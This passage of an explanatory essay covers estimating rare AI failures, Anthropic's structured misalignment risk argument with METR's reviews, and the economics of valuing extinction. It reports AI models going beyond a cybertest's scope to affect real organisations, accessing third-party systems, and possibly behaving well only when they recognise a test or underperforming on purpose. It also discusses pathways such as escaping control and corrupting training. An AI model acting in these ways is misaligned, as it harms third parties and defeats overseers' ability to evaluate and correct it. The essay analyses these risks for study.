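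The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten, and 1.7 means a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more, averaged on the same scale. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

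These results can help a developer decide whether to look harder at a model before release, but they are too rough to distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. The misalignment tests also used multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

### Measuring what almost never happens

Estimating the elicitation probability is the most computationally demanding part of this method. Sampling a behaviour that appears on average once in 10,000 answers takes many answers, and each test query needs its own estimate. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this sampling by using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses every other way of saying the same thing.

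Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model will answer a given query harmfully. They first showed that checking only one reply per query can greatly understate the risk. The open model Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, none of which used a trick to get round its training. But 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when they sampled 10,000 replies to each. For another model, Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

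To avoid sampling on that scale they use importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make a copy of the model that misbehaves more often, by shifting its internal activity in a direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. They blend the copy with the original so that it can still produce anything the original could. Then they sample k answers from the copy, have another AI model judge which are harmful, and correct for the copy's bad habits:

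estimated risk = (1 ÷ k) × Σ [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × h(x)

Here p(x) is the original's probability of giving answer x, q(x) is the copy's, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer 5% of the time and the original gives it 0.05% of the time. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer should appear about 25 times. Each appearance counts as a hundredth, so the estimate comes out at the correct 0.05%. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answer.

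In tests, the method gave similar estimates to brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

They then had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model, and found that rewording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making a person feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was five in a trillion. The most dangerous rewording meant much the same, but its estimated probability was 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. A risk estimate for one phrasing therefore gives little idea of how the model will respond when millions of people ask in their own words.

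To get from single queries to a deployment, they ask how likely it is that at least one of n queries carries a risk above some threshold τ. If the queries are independent draws from the same population, then

P(worst of n > τ) = 1 − [P(one query ≤ τ)]ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, a deployment of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including one, and a deployment of 100,000 is almost certain to. But the formula needs an estimate of that fraction. If the test set contains no queries above τ, simple counting gives a risk of zero for any n, so forecasts of this kind also use extreme value theory.

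Angell and colleagues tested this step on the 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict results for the other 70%, and the predictions followed the actual results closely. The test was fairly easy because the set they predicted was only a little over twice the size of the one they measured, and because they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which few outsiders have, and depends on the judging model detecting harm.

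### Where the statistics run out

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. A popular model may receive a billion queries in a day, which is a million times as many as a test set of 1,000. They expect the straight-line trend to continue at that scale, and it may, but nobody can practically run enough queries to check.

Both methods also assume that the test queries resemble the ones the model will face in use. But attackers adapt to a model's defences, ordinary users find new jobs for it, and the failure rate can be very different in a new setting. In a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general-release models were off. Anthropic's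 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Testing on ordinary chat queries, however many, would not have predicted that rate.

Failures may also be correlated. A million tests made up of 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 small variations each may provide little more information than 1,000 tests, in which case the upper bound is three in 1,000 instead of three in a million. The effect of rewording suggests that the variations add some information, though perhaps not a thousand times as much. In deployment, correlation can concentrate harm in time. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, for an average of one harmful output a day. If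 the failures are independent, about 63% of days will have at least one. But every copy of a model shares the same weights, so the same event could cause many copies to fail together. A thousand failures on one day in every thousand would give the same average but might be much harder for society to contain.

The most difficult problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of a million clean results, only 10,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises to three in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. If it recognises every test, clean results set no bound on that rate.

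METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence that it was aligned. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but could not agree on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Since two expert teams could not settle this after a detailed investigation, a test score alone cannot show which of the two explains a model's good behaviour.

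All the methods so far depend on somebody noticing a failure when it happens. If testers notice only a fraction d of failures, the upper bound becomes 3 ÷ (d × n). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to know d. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had unintended internet access, and found three incidents in which it had accessed real third-party systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. This is good evidence that there were no other break-ins of this kind, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour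 in general, because the first scan looked for signs of internet access.

### Anthropic's structured argument

When nobody can count the failures, a developer can still argue that they are unlikely. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does this for the models the company had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so it counts as deployed even though the public has no access to it.

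The report's section on misalignment covers a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including holding back effort on safety research, corrupting the training of future models, escaping the company's control, and undermining decisions in governments or at other AI developers. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code.

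Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations. Under Anthropic's definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. This includes scheming by a model whose answers look harmless, which a definition based on visible behaviour would miss.

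For harm that arises by accident through the eight pathways, Anthropic splits the total into three:

covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should expose it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Each of the three terms is then a product:

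probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | (see left) | Low |

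Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities, which are true by definition but help only if someone can measure the factors. The ratings are also in words, while an expected-value calculation needs numbers. If, purely for illustration, "very low" in the second row means 1% and safeguards fail to prevent 30% of the harm, the product is 0.3%. If "very low" means 0.1% and the share is 10%, the product is 0.01%. Both are reasonable readings of the same words, but they give different results in the invented case of the year's delay, where the loss was human extinction and the break-even risk reduction was 0.01 percentage points. If the delay removed all of this risk, it would be amply justified under the first reading and would only break even under the second. Anthropic's "catastrophic harm" also need not mean extinction.

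Eight claims support the ratings.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests they do poorly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far was not catastrophic and seemed to come from trying to finish the task |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Nobody has seen it in earlier models, in training or in alignment tests |
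| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, which Anthropic trusts less here, plus the difficulty of doing great harm with current abilities |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would probably catch one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from pervasive misalignment | The same safeguards, with less confidence |
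| 7. The list of pathways is sufficient | Anthropic's staff have looked for others |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to do undetected, and few people would have a motive |

### How much it proves to have seen nothing

The third and fourth claims rely most on the absence of observed evidence. Anthropic has not seen severe hidden misalignment and infers that there probably is none. The second claim relies partly on Anthropic having seen no covert behaviour behind the known failures. The seventh relies on nobody having thought of another route.

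Failing to find a problem can be evidence that there isn't one, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely people would have been to see the problem if it existed. Suppose we initially gave a model a 10% chance of severe hidden misalignment (the figures here are invented). If the checks would catch it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.1%. If they would catch it half the time, the chance falls only to 5.3%, and if they could never catch it, the chance stays at 10%.

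This is why the first claim matters, since a model with strong covert capabilities could hide misalignment from the checks meant to reveal it. In the same example, if there is a one in ten chance that the model can evade the checks completely, the risk remaining after a clean result roughly doubles, from 1.1% to 2.1%. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that several other claims would fail if the first were false. The limitations Anthropic lists include that the model may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that it may be more aware of being tested, and that models may change suddenly as they grow.

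Anthropic's tests support the first claim, since they found the relevant abilities to be weak. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he points out that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise an evaluation and underperform. Anthropic also holds that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that the tests need to work on a dangerously misaligned model, and he expects awareness to undermine them much more in that case.

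Anthropic also argues that its alignment tests remain informative because it has not trained its models specifically to do well on them. Mowshowitz is less sure, because people who know what they will measure tend to optimize for it, often without meaning to. Claude's review of the argument, included in the report, raises the same concern.

The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is less reassuring than it looks. Mowshowitz observes that the narrow condition that triggers bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested. Testers would rarely see such misalignment, even though it could be common in use.

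The fifth claim is argued differently, from the chance of noticing at least one of several harmful attempts. If each attempt has, for illustration, a 20% chance of being noticed, the developer has an 89% chance of noticing at least one in ten. Monitoring can therefore be useful even if no single check is very good. But if all ten attempts exploit the same blind spot, the chance stays near 20%. Repeated chances to notice also help little when one success does irreversible harm, though Anthropic argues separately that safeguards would limit such harms. Mowshowitz is sceptical that the company would notice at all, because by its own account it learned of the three break-ins only when it reviewed old transcripts after a similar episode at OpenAI.

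He thinks the seventh claim is wrong. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so success against those pathways does not show how well they would handle a ninth. A fairer test would use a held-out set of threats that the people building the safeguards had not seen. The problem that use differs from the tests therefore also applies to the structured argument.

### From "very low" to "low"

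Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models has risen. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for earlier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

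Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE. The argument still points to a very low covered risk, but Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain of the argument. Mowshowitz thinks the higher rating is right even if one accepts every claim. He adds that the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could never have been "very low" when the eighth claim puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low".

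The emphasis of the case also changed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) began with prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models, and then turned to the alignment assessment. The August report puts covert capabilities first. This order is better because experience with earlier models is reliable evidence only to the extent that the developer could notice what those models were doing.

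### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

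Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

The two sides agree that the risk is "low", but for different reasons, so their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. A developer that has good reason to think its models are aligned can expect some of that reason to carry over to the next model. Limited capability gives no such assurance, because the next model will be more capable by design. On METR's reasoning, delaying Mythos 5 would have removed little risk because the risk was already small. That reasoning is almost no guide to the p₀ of a much stronger successor.

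How soon that successor arrives depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research, which Anthropic's report treats as a separate threat. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is progress twice as fast as before AI began to help. The company judged that it had not reached this threshold, but it was less confident than before. In May, METR had found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this threat.

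For the August report, METR had extensive access to data that Anthropic has not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic has less time than it thought before it needs a safety case that would hold for a model capable of great harm.

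## Putting a value on the loss

The invented case used a value of $1.25 million for each of the eight billion people now alive, which put the loss from extinction at $10,000 trillion. Economists derive such values from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death.

### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount people or governments will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, divided by the number of deaths those reductions would prevent on average. Suppose 10,000 people each face a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million, which doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

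To estimate the value of a statistical life, researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from their behavior. For example, shoppers buy smoke alarms and bike helmets, and employers have to offer extra pay to people who service nuclear reactors. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies rely mainly on such wage differences and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

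People with less money pay less for safety, so a worldwide average has to be lower than the American figure. Applying that figure to everyone would raise the loss in the invented case to about $114,000 trillion. The delay would then break even at a risk reduction of 0.0009 percentage points instead of 0.01.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). The sum can exceed a year's income because the risk threatens all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

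That would be the value of removing the whole risk, but safety spending removes only part of it. Jones therefore models a representative person who divides income between consumption and safety, and who faces a single chance of extinction about ten years later. The best division is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. This gives

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

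where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Jones takes 0.01 as a low figure for effectiveness and 1% as a benchmark for the risk. Multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 gives 1.8%, his lower bound on the share of GDP worth spending each year.

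In his full model, Jones assumes that money can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk of extinction, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. In total, society would give up more than a year and a half of output to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Most of the jump from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 in the baseline solution instead of 0.01. Nobody has measured effectiveness, and Jones says only that 0.01 seems plausible. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, put two question marks over that step.

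| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
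| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Sometimes the best amount to spend is nothing. This happens when even the first dollar of safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption, which is approximately when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years of spending. WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6, because the removable risk is 0.5% and the life a person would have left after ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best level of spending would be zero. It would also be zero if money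 could remove only a tenth of the risk, or if spending were five times less effective.

The forecasts from the previous surveys lead to different conclusions under this test. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.14, which is enough to justify some spending, while the skeptical group's 0.12% gives 0.36, which is not. Both forecasts run to 2100, so the risk within ten years would be smaller.

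The invented delay passed even on the skeptical group's estimate because it reduces risk so cheaply. It removes 0.1 percentage points of risk for $1 trillion, about 1% of the world's yearly output. In Jones's baseline, the same reduction costs an average of 47% of a year's output. Anyone who borrows his high value for the loss should also check whether their own safety measure is really that much cheaper than his.

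Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be right.

Jones supports the large numbers by pointing to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that few people think that response was optimal. Lashkari adds that Covid deaths were easy to attribute and the cost of preventing them was fairly clear, whereas AI risk is more speculative. For comparison, Lashkari puts current American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

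Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death in a world that will continue without them, so it leaves out whatever is lost when families, languages and sciences end together.

Lashkari cites estimates that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5–1%. At those rates, scaling Jones's American figures down to a world average income of about $12,000 gives $1.4 million to $3.8 million a life. The invented figure of $1.25 million is therefore a little low, so it slightly understates the case for delay.

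### Why governments may not need to count the unborn

Shulman and Thornley reach their $646 billion with the same method and deliberately cautious inputs. If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, each American has at least a five in nine chance of dying. Cutting the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

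About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them alone would be $517 billion, against a cost of under $400 billion. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The value placed on the loss is better supported than the estimated risk reduction it is multiplied by. To defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the estimate means but gives little reason to believe it, and they acknowledge that a full defence would take more detail.

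Their case doesn't need longtermism, used here to mean the view that we should be particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. They think longtermism could demand extreme sacrifices, which might include paying researchers to stop work on technologies that pose only a very small risk, or building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. A government would fund such measures by raising taxes and cutting Social Security and medical care, and voters would not put up with that for long.

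Shulman and Thornley also expect the extra sacrifice to achieve little, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones have less risk left to remove. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

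One proposal is to count future people by what citizens will voluntarily pay on their behalf. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. This is a sensible limit on what a democracy can do, but it doesn't measure how bad extinction would be, since a loss can be enormous even if voters will not pay to prevent it.

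### Adding everyone who might live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives the universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If advanced technology used each star's energy for computing, it could run 10⁴² operations a second per star. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at a time. Across the supercluster, that gives 10³⁸ lives a century, or about 10²⁹ potential lives lost for every second that people delay settling it. With only biological humans, at 10 billion per star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ potential lives a second.

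Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. One percentage point of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, the 0.1-point reduction in the invented case would justify waiting a million years, far longer than the one year proposed.

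The vast-future argument in the first section uses a much smaller estimate, from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people will live during that time.

Measuring both costs and benefits in lives shows how far future lives outweigh everything else in the calculation. At $1.25 million a life, the $1 trillion cost of the hypothetical delay is equivalent to 800,000 lives. The delay saves 8 million living people in expectation, ten times as many. If 10¹⁶ future lives are also at stake, the expected saving rises to 10 trillion lives, and the delay would be worth having even if it cost 10,000 years of the world's output, so no plausible estimate of AI's ordinary benefits could change the answer.

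Bostrom's argument assumes that future lives are worth living, that each counts in full however many others there are, and that their distance in time makes little difference. It also assumes that humanity will last for an extremely long time if it survives the present danger. Thorstad objects mainly to this last assumption.

### What constant risk does to the future

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

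W = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Multiplying this series by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so W − (1 − r)W = v(1 − r). The left-hand side is rW, which means that

W = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for all the later ones, which together make v ÷ r. The gain is

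f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out because a higher r means there is more danger to remove, but the people who are saved can expect fewer centuries afterwards. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century. For a cut measured in percentage points, as in the invented case, the gain is the cut multiplied by v ÷ r, so the same cut is worth less when the total risk is higher.

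In the invented case, suppose that $1.25 million pays for 40 remaining years of life. A century with eight billion people is then worth $25,000 trillion. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% every century, lowering that risk once by 0.1 percentage points is worth $125 trillion. That is 12.5 times the figure for living people alone, but only a hundred-thousandth of the figure for 10¹⁶ future lives.

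A growing civilisation does not make reducing risk astronomically valuable unless risk is also low. Thorstad considers a case where the value of a century rises with the cube of the number of centuries elapsed, as it might if people settled space in every direction. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 centuries like the present one at 20% risk, and about 75 million at 0.2% risk. Reducing risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If each century has the same value v and risk is 20%, a cut of a tenth in all centuries is worth five-ninths of v, and a cut of nine-tenths is worth 45v.

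Thorstad acknowledges that this does little to weaken the case for measures already justified by the protection they give people alive today. He disputes the much stronger claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

### If the danger ends

People who think that the risk is high now and the future still vast usually believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which risk falls to a very low level. Thorstad adds this to the model. If the danger lasts N centuries, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

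f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

where V is the value of the safe future that follows. The first term can never exceed v. The second can be huge, but only if N is small and the later risk is tiny. The table gives Thorstad's results for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
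| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend, with a long life ahead if they survive, and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Even the best entry in the table is far below Bostrom's figures. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the later risk would have to be about one in 10 million per century.

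One reason to expect risk to fall is that richer societies can afford more safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that where risky technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making a planner willing to pay more for safety. Responding to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, Thorstad objected that governments do not spend as a planner would, because each country would rather leave the cost to others. He also pointed out that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

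Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth. He also thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to support the enormous fall in risk the argument depends on.

In a footnote, though, he sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself ends the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main argument. The risk of nuclear war accumulates for as long as nuclear weapons exist, but humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. If the arrival goes well, a benign system with a permanent advantage over all its rivals might also suppress the other risks. The reply puts the chance that something, AI or otherwise,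 will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%.

The reply depends on the part about other risks. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimate of a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century. If that risk alone continued at the same rate, surviving AI would lead to a future worth only about 32 centuries. The reply therefore has to assume that nearly every serious risk ends and that none returns for millions of years. If a single AI system is to achieve this, people also have to be right that it is benign, since permanent control by the wrong system would itself be an existential catastrophe.

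On the forum, Thorstad has answered the general hypothesis by saying that quantities in nature rarely rise, then fall almost to nothing and stay there forever. Without specific reasons to expect such a pattern, he would put its probability below one in a million, perhaps below one in a billion.

Suppose the danger ends after this century and a billion safe years follow. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth 200,000v if this were certain, 10,000v if it had a 5% chance of being true, and only 0.2v if it had a one-in-a-million chance. One in a million seems too low for AI, because the reply gives specific reasons to think that lasting safety is possible, but those reasons don't establish a figure of 5%. Anyone who defends the astronomical conclusion with a much smaller probability and a still larger future must also defend fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain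 beats any certain modest gain.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count in a decision. Very few future people meet this condition, because almost any major decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations wrongs nobody.

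Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He writes that if extinction takes an average of 40 years from each living person, it is a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it becomes one important goal among several. The invented case already includes only living people, so this view does not change its loss or break-even point.

But the view can change how much harm waiting does. Bostrom thinks there is at least a small chance that advanced technology will let some people alive today live vastly longer. They would gain enormously from surviving until then, and some will die of old age if it comes late. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed. Bostrom returned to this problem in a 2026 paper on timing. In the invented case, the delay saves a net 7.2 million lives. If it also held back medical advances that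 would have saved more people than that, it would do more harm than good.

### Discounting

Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives. American agencies use rates from 2% to 7% a year, partly because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer good things sooner. If the catastrophe in the invented case would strike ten years after deployment, a rate of 7% cuts the $10 trillion benefit of the delay to $5.1 trillion, still well above the cost. At that rate, the delay would stop being worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than 34 years away.

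Discounting has a much greater effect on the value of the vast future. At a constant rate of 2%, an endless series of equally good years is worth the same as 50 years now, and at 7% it is worth about 14. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold under some discounting, but no rate that governments ordinarily use would leave an astronomical value.

Many philosophers reject discounting for time alone, since a death is no less bad if it happens later. Discounting for the chance that the future never arrives is easier to defend. *The Economics of p(doom)* explains that a constant yearly chance of extinction m adds to the discount rate, turning ρ into ρ + m. Thorstad's r has the same effect, so putting a constant risk into his model and also raising the discount rate for extinction would count the risk twice.

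Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that a greater threat of extinction makes people discount the future more, which leaves them less willing to prevent extinction. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't work if everyone dies. The finding may help explain why societies neglect such risks. It is a poor reason to reject a measure that would remove the threat, because the future should be discounted only for the danger that remains once the measure is in place.

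Uncertainty about the extinction rate also makes the future more valuable than an average rate suggests. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, at which humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01%, the average is 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, whereas averaging the rates first would give about 1,800.

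The table applies these views to the invented delay. All the figures are illustrative.

| What counts | Loss from extinction | Value of the delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, disaster in ten years, discounted at 7% | $5,100 trillion | $5.1 trillion | 1 in 5,100 |
| Living people, no discounting | $10,000 trillion | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| All future years, discounted at 2% | $12,500 trillion | $12.5 trillion | 1 in 12,500 |
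| All future centuries, each with a 20% risk | $125,000 trillion | $125 trillion | 1 in 125,000 |
| 10¹⁶ future lives, no discounting | $12.5 billion trillion | $12.5 million trillion | 1 in 12.5 billion |

The delay is worthwhile in every row if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in 1,000. Its supporters could have overstated that reduction by a factor of 5 in the top row, 10 in the next and about 12 million in the last before the delay stopped being worthwhile.

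## When rare, extreme losses dominate the average

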